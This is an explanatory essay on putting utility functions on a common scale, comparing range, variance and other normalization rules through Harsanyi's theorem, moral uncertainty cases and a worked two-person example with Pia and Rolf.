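# Putting utility functions on a common scale before adding or bargaining

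## Why utilities cannot simply be added

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that an agent prefers whichever option, or gamble between options, has the higher expected value. Economists use these functions to describe what people want, and moral philosophers use similar ones to describe how ethical theories rank actions. Both often need to combine several functions into one decision, since a planner may have to choose for many people and a single person may give some credence to several moral theories. Each function has an arbitrary unit and an arbitrary zero point, so the sum of their values means nothing until they are put on a common scale. Rules for doing this are called normalization rules. Some make the gap between the best and worst options the same for every agent, while others do this for the variance of each agent's utilities. Bargaining rules are a separate family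 that pick an outcome without a common scale.

### Numbers from gambles

Suppose Rolf faces four options, A, B, C and D. He likes C best and B least, and is indifferent between A and D. We can give C the number 10 and B the number 0, though any two numbers would do as long as C's is higher. To find A's number, we look for the gamble between C and B that Rolf finds exactly as good as getting A for certain. If that gamble has a one in ten chance of C and a nine in ten chance of B, its expected value is 1, so A and D both get a 1.

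Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, build a scale this way with bananas, strawberries and coconuts, and explain why it ranks every other gamble correctly. The agent has to obey four axioms. Any two gambles must be rankable (completeness), the ranking must be transitive, adding the same chance of a third prospect to two gambles must not change which is better (independence), and no prospect may be so good or so bad that a small enough probability cannot offset it (continuity). Such an agent can replace each option in a gamble with an equally good gamble between the best and worst options. This reduces every gamble to a single probability of getting the best option, and a higher probability is better.

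If we had assigned 25 to C and 5 to B, then A and D would both have come out at 7. Each new number is twice the old one, plus 5. Replacing u by au + b, with a greater than 0, is called a positive affine transformation. It leaves every preference unchanged, because the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. These are the only changes we can make to the scale, because once the best and worst options have their numbers, the gambles determine the rest. So we can meaningfully say that the step from A to C is nine times as large for Rolf as the step from B to A. But we can't tell from his gambles how large either step is compared with a step of someone else's.

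### Pia and Rolf

Another person, Pia, likes A and B equally, likes C and D equally, and prefers A or B to C or D. Utilities of 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D represent her preferences.

| Option | Pia | Rolf | Sum | Sum with Pia's numbers times 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C has the highest raw sum, with 10 against 2 for A. Multiplying Pia's numbers by 100 gives A the highest sum, with 101 against 10 for C. Pia's preferences, including those over gambles, are the same in both columns.

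Adding a constant to one person's utilities, by contrast, does not change how the options rank by total utility. If we add 1,000 to each of Pia's numbers, C still beats A by 8, since every option gains the same amount. This is why the economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, separates comparisons of utility levels from comparisons of utility differences. The utility-based version of John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off person requires comparing levels, because applying it means identifying who is worst off. Ranking options by total utility requires comparing only differences, so people's utilities must share a common unit but not a common zero.

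Options B and D never have the highest sum, whatever the units, because A is as good as B for Pia and better for Rolf, and as good as D for Rolf and better for Pia. A and C are both Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for someone and worse for no one. Moving from A to C lowers Pia's utility by 1 and raises Rolf's by 9, so C has the higher sum when the multiplier on Pia's utilities, relative to Rolf's, is below 9, and A does when it is above 9.

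### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the main reason to think that combining utilities in some way other than adding would not avoid the problem. Suppose that each person's preferences and the group's ranking all obey the expected-utility axioms. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity: if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also finds it better, the group ranks it higher. Then the group's choices maximize a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights.

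Each gamble gives Pia an expected utility x and Rolf an expected utility y. If two gambles have the same x and y, Pia and Rolf are each indifferent between them, so the group must be indifferent too. The group's utility W therefore depends only on x and y. Now suppose a mixture gives one gamble with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. Its x and y are the averages of the two gambles' values, weighted by those probabilities. Because the group also obeys the axioms, the mixture's W is the same weighted average of the two gambles' W. A function that treats every mixture this way must be linear, so W = mx + ny + c for some constants m, n and c. The constant c never affects a choice, and respect for unanimity makes m and n positive.

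For example, a gamble with a 90% chance of B and a 10% chance of C gives Pia an expected utility of 0.9 and Rolf an expected utility of 1. A gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of D gives them the same expected utilities, so the group must be indifferent between the two. Equating the expected values of W for the two gambles gives W(C) − W(D) = 9[W(A) − W(B)]. Raising Rolf's utility from 1 to 10 must therefore count nine times as much as raising it from 0 to 1, whatever Pia's utility is, so the group cannot give less weight to Rolf's gains as he gets further ahead.

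But the premises allow any positive ratio between W(A) − W(D), the value of one point for Pia, and W(A) − W(B), the value of one point for Rolf. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from this gap and add axioms to fix the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that choosing weights is the same task as choosing units. Since the unit is arbitrary, one can multiply each person's numbers by that person's weight and take a plain sum.

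*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the unanimity condition still yield a rule close to a weighted sum. This result does not resolve objections to the premises themselves. Some critics reject the independence axiom, or hold that unanimity should bind only when outcomes are certain.

The utilities that the theorem adds up are also numbers derived from preferences over gambles, and they need not be proportional to well-being. For example, if utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a summed utility of about 4.5, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. Amartya Sen objected on these grounds that the theorem by itself does not support utilitarianism, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that one also needs the claim that utility is proportional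 to well-being. Even an agreed set of weights for Pia and Rolf would therefore apply to their preferences over gambles, which may not measure how well their lives go.

### The same problem inside one head

A single person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces the same difficulty. Here the counterpart of utility is choice-worthiness, the strength of the reasons for an option according to one theory. A popular proposal is to maximize expected choice-worthiness, which means multiplying each theory's choice-worthiness for an option by one's credence in that theory, adding the products, and choosing the option with the highest total. But credences supply only part of the weights, because they don't convert the theories' choice-worthiness into common units.

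*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) illustrates this with two closely related theories. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average well-being, while total utilitarianism ranks them by total well-being. In a world with one inhabitant, the average equals the total, so it seems natural to equate the theories there and count one unit of average well-being as much as one unit of total well-being.

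*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) quotes an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If the average starts at 1, it falls by half a unit, while the total rises by 6 billion units. Maximizing expected choice-worthiness then favours the policy unless one is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism.

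Equating the theories at a world of 10^100 people reverses the result. Giving everyone there one more unit of well-being adds 1 to the average and 10^100 to the total, so treating those two gains as equal makes a unit of average worth 10^100 units of total. This exchange rate acts like Pia's multiplier, but is larger. In Hedden's case, the half unit of average now outweighs the 6 billion units of total unless one's credence in average utilitarianism is below roughly one in 10^90. Hedden did not think an intermediate exchange rate would help, because for a given fall in average happiness, the average view would still dominate for small population increases and the total view for large ones.

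Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept that total utilitarianism should dominate. That is harder to accept when more extreme theories are included. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* adds "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. Nobody holds this theory, but with ten thousand people the factor is 2 to the power 10,000, so even a minute credence in it is enough to settle the decision.

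### What a common scale is for

It helps to decide what a method is for before choosing one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three aims, and an objection that rules out a method under one aim may not matter under another.

A common scale may be meant to report a real comparison. If so, the right scale for Pia and Rolf reflects how much C actually matters to Rolf and how much Pia would lose if C were chosen. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a pair of theories where the right answer seems plain. Both are utilitarian and value human welfare identically, but one also counts animals. Surely saving a human life matters equally on both, and the theory that counts animals has more at stake overall. A rule that gives every theory the same spread of choice-worthiness contradicts this, so it is false as a report.

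One may also accept that a real comparison exists but want to correct it for fairness. Even if Rolf's preferences really are enormously stronger than anyone else's, a group might not want to let him settle every question. Similarly, suppose a moral theory forbids lying unless the benefit is at least as great as saving 10^100 lives. If it agrees with ordinary utilitarianism on the value of a life, a credence of 0.0001% in it is enough to forbid lying to save billions. Scaling down the strict theory's utilities avoids this. The rescaled utilities no longer match the true stakes, but this is no objection because the correction is meant to change them. A stronger objection is that it is not clear that one can be unfair to a theory, as one can to a person. If a theory has low stakes in a decision, there seems to be no reason to represent them as higher.

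The remaining aim is to reach a compromise where no real comparison exists. Rolf's gain from C is then neither larger nor smaller than Pia's loss, and a common scale is only a way to reach a decision both could regard as even-handed. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend variance normalization as this kind of compromise between theories. Critics of a similar rule had complained that it cannot treat a decision as mattering more to one theory than to another, and that it compares the same two options differently in different decisions. The three reply that a rule which makes no claim about real stakes cannot get them wrong. A compromise can still be criticized for the choices it leads to.

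### The sceptic

Some economists and philosophers, most influentially Lionel Robbins in economics, think that no comparison of any of these kinds is justified. The argument about people starts from the fact that we know our own satisfactions by introspection and other people's only indirectly. In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa put it in terms of measurement, writing that there seems to be no "outside thing" that both people could measure to relate their units. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) takes this passage as its starting point. The argument about moral theories is similar. If a theory amounts to a ranking of prospects, its unit is arbitrary, so it is meaningless to claim that one theory's unit is larger than another's.

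Harsanyi thought that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing different people's utilities. Someone with a spare concert ticket can usually guess which friend would enjoy it most. People's utility functions differ because of their upbringing, genes and experience, and if general psychological laws connect these to satisfaction, then a comparison is a factual estimate, however rough. He conceded that he might never find out whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim.

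Caradonna and Raines use another kind of outside standard. If, for each person, an extra unit of some good adds the same amount to utility whatever else that person has, the good can serve as a common unit of measurement. They do not claim that the resulting numbers match anyone's feelings. Often several goods meet this condition, and different goods generally lead to different group rankings, so one must still choose which good to use.

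Harsanyi had another answer, which requires no access to anyone's mind. Anyone who accepts the theorem's premises already trades off one person's utility against another's. Suppose a sceptic must choose for Pia and Rolf, obeys the axioms and respects unanimity. If the sceptic picks C, they give less weight to one of Pia's points than to nine of Rolf's, whatever they believe about comparisons. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi compared this to probability, where a rational agent acts as if assigning probabilities to hypotheses even when the evidence is too thin to support those probabilities.

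I find this answer effective against someone who hopes to make such choices without weighing people against each other.

This argument is weaker against someone who doubts that any particular weights are right, because an implied weight may be just the chooser's own preference. The sceptic can also give up completeness, ranking A above B and D but leaving A and C unranked. This is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between A and C.

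## Rescaling each utility function by its spread

To choose between A and C for Pia and Rolf, we need a unit for each person's utilities. One way to get it is to measure how spread out each person's utilities are and divide them by that measure, so that everyone's utilities have the same spread. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord compare six measures of spread in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

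Range normalization divides each utility function by the gap between its best and worst options. Economists call it the zero-one rule, because it lets everyone's worst option be set to 0 and everyone's best to 1. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories. Max-mean normalization divides by the gap between the best option and the average, and mean-min normalization by the gap between the average and the worst. Andrew Sepielli introduced max-mean, and Amartya Sen an equivalent of mean-min, solely to argue that range normalization was an arbitrary choice among several rules that look equally fair.

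The 2020 paper introduces the other three methods, which take every option into account. Variance normalization equalizes the variance, which is the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean. Another method equalizes the mean absolute deviation from the median, which is the average distance between an option's utility and the median utility. The last equalizes the mean absolute difference, which is the average gap between the utilities of two options.

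Averaging a person's utilities requires a weight for each option, and these weights together are called a measure over options. The results below use equal weights for A, B, C and D. A different list of options or different weights could change the results, as "Testing a rescaling method" explains. Rolf's utilities are 1, 0, 10 and 1, with a mean of 3. Their squared distances from the mean are 4, 9, 49 and 4, so the variance is 16.5 and the standard deviation is its square root, about 4.06. Pia's utilities all lie 0.5 from her mean, so her variance is 0.25 and her standard deviation is 0.5.

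| Method | Pia's spread | Rolf's spread | Multiplier on Pia, relative to Rolf | Total for A | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Max-mean | 0.5 | 7 | 14 | 2.14 | 1.43 |
| Mean-min | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| Variance (using the standard deviation) | 0.5 | 4.06 | 8.12 | 2.25 | 2.46 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.40 | 4.00 |
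| Mean absolute difference | 0.67 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.70 | 2.00 |

A wins when the multiplier on Pia's utilities is above 9, so range and max-mean pick A and the other four methods pick C. The methods disagree because one option is far better for Rolf than the other three, which are close together. Range and max-mean both measure the distance up to that best option's utility, so they give Rolf a large spread and shrink his utilities a lot. The other methods give more weight to the three options near the bottom.

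Variance normalization divides each utility function by its standard deviation. The standard deviation grows by the same factor as the numbers, so the result doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit. Some summaries of the method say it divides by the variance, but that would not remove the unit. With Pia's original numbers, dividing by the variance gives A a total of 4.06 and C a total of 0.61. If we first multiply her numbers by 100, her variance grows by a factor of 10,000, and A's total falls to 0.10 while C's stays at 0.61. The choice changes from A to C although nobody's preferences have changed.

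One can also subtract each person's mean before dividing, as *Moral Uncertainty* suggests. The results are standard scores, or z-scores, which statisticians use to compare marks from different exams. Pia's scores are 1 for A and B and −1 for C and D, and Rolf's are 1.72 for C, −0.74 for B and −0.49 for the other two. C still beats A by about 0.22. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no spread to divide by, but one can leave them out because their utilities never affect the choice.

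### Equal say

Sen and Sepielli thought that nothing could justify picking one of these rules over the others. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that we can judge the rules by how well they give theories equal say, meaning equal influence on the decision for theories held with equal credence. Lockhart had already defended range normalization in this spirit, comparing it to an election in which every vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels.

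The near-absolutist theory described earlier shows why one might want such a principle. Without rescaling, a credence of 0.0001% in that theory counts against a lie as heavily as the loss of 10^94 lives would. Equal say should prevent this. If we are nearly certain of a theory, our way of handling uncertainty should not generally recommend actions that are terrible according to it.

Philosophers call the problem fanaticism. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define it mathematically and avoid it by replacing the expected value with a median or a trimmed mean across theories, which reduces the influence of extreme evaluations without equalizing spreads.

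One objection to equal say is that we cannot be unfair to a theory. If we have too little credence in Kantianism, we should raise that credence, not the stakes. This is a strong objection to using equal say to find out how theories really compare, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on that question.

The objection has less force when a common scale is only a compromise. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that if there is no fact about how two theories compare, it makes no sense to say that one has higher stakes in general. The objection doesn't arise for Pia and Rolf, because both are people and either could complain of unfair treatment. But if C really does matter more to Rolf than anything here matters to Pia, he might complain that equal influence ignores this.

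### Mirror images and Sophie's lie

Suppose someone has the reverse of Rolf's preferences, with utilities of 9 for A and D, 10 for B and 0 for C. This person loses whatever Rolf gains from a change, so the two should cancel out if they have equal say. They do under four of the methods, because reversing a set of utilities does not change its range, its variance or either of the mean absolute measures. Max-mean, however, divides Rolf's utilities by 7 and his opposite's by 3. This gives his opposite more than twice his influence, and a group of the two would choose B, the opposite's favourite. Mean-min has the reverse bias and would choose C, Rolf's favourite. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both methods for this reason.

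The same requirement appears in *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* as "utility reflection". But that post also interprets max-mean in a way that makes the asymmetry less strange. An agent who did not know its own utility function would have to pick at random and would get the mean on average. The gap between the maximum and the mean is therefore what the agent would gain on average by learning its utility function. Rolf gains 7 by getting his way rather than a random choice. His opposite gains only 3, because a random choice usually avoids C anyway. Someone who wants to equalize what each person gains over a random choice could accept max-mean and its bias.

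The case against range normalization involves Sophie, who can save her family of four from a murderer by lying. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying, and 99% in a utilitarian theory in which value has an upper limit, at ten billion happy lives, and a lower limit, at ten billion lives of agony. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as a drop from the upper limit to the lower one is on the utilitarian theory. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, that drop is equivalent to losing 20 billion happy lives. Saving four lives is worth one five-billionth of that, which is far too little to outweigh a 1% chance of doing something absolutely wrong. Under range normalization, Sophie should not lie even if her credence in absolutism is 0.000001%.

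This happens because the absolutist theory puts almost every option at one of two levels, permitted or forbidden, so when it ranks one option above another, they nearly always differ by its full range. The utilitarian theory's range depends on extreme outcomes that Sophie can almost never bring about. Variance normalization partly corrects for this, because a theory with most of its options at the two ends has a standard deviation that is large relative to its range.

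The case assumes that the range covers every option Sophie might ever face, whereas Lockhart equalized ranges within each decision. Under his version, if her only options are lying and telling the truth, the difference in value between those options is the same size for both theories, so she should lie because she has 99% credence in utilitarianism.

Variance normalization may also forbid the lie. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options, so permitted and forbidden options are two standard deviations apart. Lying then has an expected cost of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The expected gain from saving four lives is 0.99 × 4 divided by the utilitarian theory's standard deviation in lives. This gain exceeds 0.02 only if that standard deviation is below about 200 lives. If the options include enough policies that affect millions of people, the standard deviation will be above that threshold,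 and Sophie still has to tell the murderer the truth. The example shows that range normalization can give a theory far too much influence, but whether variance normalization gives it the right amount depends on the measure over options.

### Distance from indifference

Cases like these cannot decide between the methods that treat mirror images alike, so Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also try to define equal say mathematically. If someone's utility function is flat, meaning it gives every option the same utility, adding it to the total never changes the choice. Shrinking anyone's utilities towards a flat function reduces their influence. This suggests measuring a person's say by the distance from their utility function to the nearest flat one. People then have equal say when their utility functions are rescaled so that this distance is the same for everyone.

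We can treat each list of utilities as a point in space. Pia is at (1, 1, 0, 0) and Rolf at (1, 0, 10, 1), and the flat functions (a, a, a, a) form a line. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the nearest point on that line is the one where a is the person's mean utility. Rolf's distance from the line is the square root of 4 + 9 + 49 + 4, or 8.12, and Pia's is 1. In general the distance is √n times the standard deviation, where n is the number of options, so giving everyone the same distance gives everyone the same variance. The paper leaves out the factor √n, which doesn't matter because it is the same for everyone.

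Other definitions of distance lead to other methods. The l1 metric adds up the differences along each coordinate, which puts the nearest flat function at the median. Rolf's distance is 0 + 1 + 9 + 0 = 10 and Pia's is 2, so this metric leads to the mean absolute deviation from the median. The l-infinity metric counts only the largest difference on any coordinate, which puts the nearest flat function halfway between the best and worst options. The distance is always half the range, 5 for Rolf and 0.5 for Pia, so this metric leads to range normalization. The same idea of equal say therefore picks C under two of these metrics and A under the l-infinity metric.

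Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that Euclidean distance is not obviously the right choice. It belongs to an infinite family of similar metrics that runs from l1 to l-infinity. In its favour, they point out that it is the only one that treats all directions in the space alike.

It is not clear why treating all directions alike should matter for fairness. The axes of the space are options, and a fair rule should not depend on the order of the options. Every metric in the family already meets that requirement, and also gives mirror-image theories the same distance. Treating all directions alike adds a further symmetry, under rotations that blend the utility of one option with that of another. This symmetry simplifies the geometry, but it doesn't correspond to any complaint that Pia or Rolf could make.

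### Voting power

The other formal argument is directly about influence over choices. In voting theory, a voter's power is the chance that their vote decides the election if every combination of the other votes is equally likely. Moral theories have credences instead of votes, so Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask what happens when we add a tiny amount of credence p to one theory without knowing how the rest of our credence is divided.

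Suppose the theory ranks A above B by a gap of d on the common scale. Extra credence p in the theory moves the total in A's favour by about p times d, which changes the choice from B to A only if B was ahead by less than that. For small p, the chance that B's lead falls in this interval is proportional to the interval's width, and so to d. Summed over all pairs of options, a theory's chance of being decisive is proportional to the mean absolute difference between its utilities. If equal say means an equal chance of being decisive, the mean absolute difference is the measure to equalize.

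But some decisions have higher stakes than others. Under utilitarianism, a decision about a million deaths matters much more than one about a pinprick. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore prefer to weight each chance of being decisive by the utility the theory assigns to the gain. That gain is also d, so each pair now contributes d squared. The average squared difference between two options drawn independently is twice the variance. This average is 33 for Rolf and 0.5 for Pia. Giving theories equal say in this sense leads to variance normalization.

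The proof depends on assumptions of ignorance. No option can be the favourite at the start, so relabelling the options must leave the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities must vary smoothly and allow close contests between any two options. The chance that an option is available must not depend on which others are. A further technical condition keeps the averages finite.

Real decisions are not like this. We may have to choose between lying to the murderer and telling him the truth, but never between either of these and a change in tax policy. Nor do we assign our credences in ignorance. Nearly every moral theory condemns torturing people for fun, so extra credence in a theory that condemns it especially strongly will hardly ever change a decision. Yet that strong condemnation adds to the theory's variance, so dividing by the standard deviation reduces the theory's influence on everything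 else. The proof concerns equal say in the abstract and doesn't guarantee Pia and Rolf equal influence over the choice they face. Voting theorists accept a similar gap between a voter's power in the abstract and their influence in a particular election.

Weighting by gains also requires a common unit, which is what the method was supposed to provide. The plain chance of being decisive avoids this problem because probabilities are already on a common scale, so we can say that two theories are equally likely to be decisive without comparing their utilities. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord respond by requiring that gains be measured on the same scale used to make the choice. Only variance normalization meets this requirement, but that result depends heavily on the requirement itself. If we instead measured each theory's gain as a share of the gap between its best and worst options, the same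 calculation would lead us to divide by the ratio of the variance to the range. Pia's multiplier would then be 6.6 instead of 8.12.

### How far the case for variance goes

A third route to a similar rule comes from machine learning. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained software agents on simple trolley problems and gave each moral theory an equal budget of votes, scaled by credence. Without restrictions on how the votes were cast, the result was tactical voting. A theory that slightly favoured one action could put all its votes on it, and a good compromise could lose because no theory ranked it first. Ecoffet and Lehman then required each theory's votes to be a rescaled copy of its own utilities. Under certain assumptions, equal budgets then led to a form of variance normalization.

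Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively conclude that variance normalization is the best of the six methods. It is the only one that both of their formal arguments can support, and it follows from what they consider the most natural version of each. *Moral Uncertainty* makes the stronger claim that only variance normalization provides equal say, on either way of making that idea precise. The 2020 paper doesn't support this claim, since it also derives range normalization and the two mean absolute measures from other versions of the same arguments.

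Calling a choice "most natural" is better justified in the voting argument than in the distance argument. There is a good reason to care about how much a theory gains as well as how often its preferred option wins, even if measuring the gain takes an extra assumption. The preference for Euclidean distance is closer to mathematical taste. Separate arguments lead to variance, which is some evidence for it, but each depends on a choice that introduces squares, and other choices would lead to a different measure.

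For Pia and Rolf, we choose C whether we normalize by the variance or the mean absolute difference. The choice between variance and range does matter, and neither proof settles it. The distance argument supports range normalization if we adopt the l-infinity metric, so the main reason to reject range normalization is still the kind of result it gives in Sophie's case.

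## Testing a rescaling method

Sophie's case counts against range normalization, but a rescaling method also has to work from one decision to the next, and when the list of options changes or people lie or learn something new. Range normalization does better than variance normalization on some of these tests.

### Consistency across decisions

Philosophers call a method narrow if it rescales within each decision, as Lockhart's does. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that every narrow method can recommend options in a cycle. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in theory R and 0.3 in each of S and T, and the theories value three options as follows.

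| Option | R (0.4) | S (0.3) | T (0.3) | Credence-weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

When only two options are available, the gap between them is each theory's whole spread, so a narrow method makes that gap the same size for all three theories. The option preferred by theories with more total credence then wins. R and T prefer Y to X, so Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3. R and S prefer Z to Y, so Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3. But S and T prefer X to Z, so X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4. Someone who would pay a little for each improvement could trade X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X, and end up with X again but less money.

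We can fix this by rescaling once, over all the decisions one might face. R, S and T each assign the values 0, 1 and 2 to the three options, so they already have the same spread and we can use the totals in the last column. Z now beats Y and Y beats X, whichever options are on offer.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer this broad form. They think the cycles may not be decisive, and are more concerned that narrow methods ignore differences in stakes. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a narrow method makes every choice between two options matter equally to every theory that isn't indifferent. Under a narrow method, Pia and Rolf would always tie on a choice between A and C alone, whichever measure of spread we used.

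A broad method needs a probability for each set of options a person might face. If these probabilities came from the person's current credences, the scale would change with every decision and every new fact. The person could then choose an option knowing they would later wish they had chosen differently. The three therefore use a fundamental prior, the probabilities a person starts with before any evidence. Sepielli had suggested including every conceivable option instead, but on many moral views an option's choice-worthiness depends on what else is available, so it may not have a single value to include.

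Pia and Rolf may have different priors, which raises the question of whose to use. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that groups face this problem anyway. When people disagree about probabilities, a group cannot both have coherent preferences and respect unanimity, so it already needs one agreed set of probabilities.

The main drawback is that hardly anyone could apply a broad method exactly. Sophie would need to know, for each theory, where lying to a murderer falls among all the options she might ever face. The three reply that they are describing which choice is correct, which is a separate question from what procedure people should follow. This reply works if a common scale represents or corrects a real comparison. It is weaker if the scale is only a device for reaching a compromise, since a compromise that nobody can work out doesn't settle anything.

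### The list of options

Suppose Pia and Rolf treat A, B, C and D as the complete list. Nobody would choose D over A, so deleting D should make no difference. The table gives the totals for A and C after this and two other changes to the list.

| List of options | Variance: A | Variance: C | Range: A | Range: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 2.25 | 2.46 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| D deleted | 2.34 | 2.22 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
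| B deleted | 2.36 | 2.36 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| C listed twice | 2.26 | 2.18 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Under variance normalization, deleting D switches the winner from C to A. D is near the bottom of Rolf's scale, and removing it raises his standard deviation from 4.06 to 4.50, which shrinks his rescaled utilities. Pia's standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.47, which enlarges hers. Listing C twice has a similar effect and also makes C lose to A. If Pia writes the list of options, she can get A chosen by making either change.

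These results violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that removing an unchosen option leaves the choice unchanged. D and the copy of C don't affect range normalization, but it violates the condition too. B is Rolf's worst option, so deleting it cuts his range from 10 to 9 and turns A's lead into a tie.

Every rescaling method has this problem, because to say that Rolf prefers C to A more strongly than Pia prefers A to C, we have to look at how each of them compares A and C with other options. Dhillon and Mertens start from this point in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999). The economist Kenneth Arrow had required a group's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. He proved that no rule could meet this and a few other mild conditions without making one person a dictator. Dhillon and Mertens weakened his conditions, chiefly by letting the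 group's ranking respond to the intensity of people's preferences, and proved that only range normalization meets the weaker conditions.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, simplify the axioms and the proof. Under their version of independence, an option is irrelevant only if everyone regards it as equivalent to a lottery over the other options. A copy of C is irrelevant because it is equivalent to getting C for certain, but B is relevant because Rolf likes it less than any lottery over A, C and D. Range normalization therefore satisfies this version even though deleting B produces a tie, while variance normalization fails it. The other axioms require that the trade-off between two people depend only on their own preferences, and that the group treat everyone alike. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it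 does not cover Pia and Rolf. Börgers and Choo present the axioms as a description of a planner's choices, and do not argue that a planner ought to satisfy them.

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) use an axiom that does apply to two people. They measure the strength of a preference as a change in the chance of getting one's best outcome rather than one's worst. For Pia, moving from C to A is like raising that chance from 0 to 1. For Rolf, moving from A to C is like raising it from 0.1 to 1. Under the axiom, the group is indifferent when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. Here Pia's preference is stronger, by 1 to 0.9, so the rule picks A. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that comparing strengths this way is a normative assumption, which treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

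Range also has the best formal properties of the five methods in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. It is the only one unaffected by duplicates, and unlike variance, it is also unaffected by irrelevant details. Suppose a coin toss will select one of two decisions, one that matters only to Pia and one that matters only to Rolf, and each option is a plan covering both. The notice announcing Rolf's decision is equally likely to be in blue or black ink, so a plan can specify a different choice for each colour. If all plans have equal weight, Rolf's utility now averages two independent choices, which halves its variance. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes his utilities 41% larger relative to Pia's, although the ink colour matters to neither of them.

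Stuart Armstrong, who made this comparison, considers such sensitivity a big worry. But he also finds it unclear why the worst possible outcome should affect the scale, as it does under range normalization, and suspects that this invites extortion. A commenter on the post pointed out that one can estimate variance from a random sample of options, while finding the range means searching for the extremes.

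Defenders of variance can handle duplicates by adjusting the measure over options. If the two copies of C split C's original weight, so that each gets an eighth, the totals return to 2.25 for A and 2.46 for C. Fixing the measure in advance also handles D, because removing D from the menu then doesn't change the scale.

But something must justify the weights. If A, B and C share equally whatever weight D does not get, C wins only if D has more than one thirteenth of the total. The result therefore depends on the weight we give an option nobody would choose, and Pia's and Rolf's preferences don't determine that weight. A fundamental prior would supply a number, but on the subjective view of probability that number is just a psychological fact about whoever is choosing.

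### Honest reporting

Rescaling people's utilities raises a problem that rescaling the choice-worthiness assigned by moral theories does not, because people can lie. Under range normalization, A beats C by 1.10 to 1.00 if Pia and Rolf are honest. If Rolf reports 0 for A, as he does for B, A's total falls to 1.00 and all three options tie. Drawing lots among them gives Rolf an expected utility of about 3.7, compared with 1 from A.

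People who exaggerate in this way may end up rating every option 0 or 1. If everyone does this, range normalization becomes approval voting, in which people mark the options they find acceptable and the option with the most marks wins. Sobel, in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, studies people who divide a stock of goods by this method and may misreport their utilities. One stable result is the division a market would produce if everyone had the same income and traded on their true preferences. Under some conditions, such divisions are the only stable results in which nobody randomizes, so lying under range normalization need not lead to an unfair division.

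Exaggerating also raises the variance of a report, so variance normalization scales the report down. But Pia can still gain by lying if she knows what Rolf will report. If she is honest, C beats A by 2.46 to 2.25. If she reports 0 for B, her standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.43, and A wins by 2.56 to 2.46. B had no chance of winning, so supporting it honestly only reduced the weight of her support for A.

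The same lie can leave Pia worse off if she is wrong about Rolf's utilities. Suppose his utilities for A, B, C and D are really 0, 5, 10 and 1. If Pia is honest, B wins with a total of 3.27 to C's 2.54, and she likes B as much as A. If she reports 0 for B, C wins.

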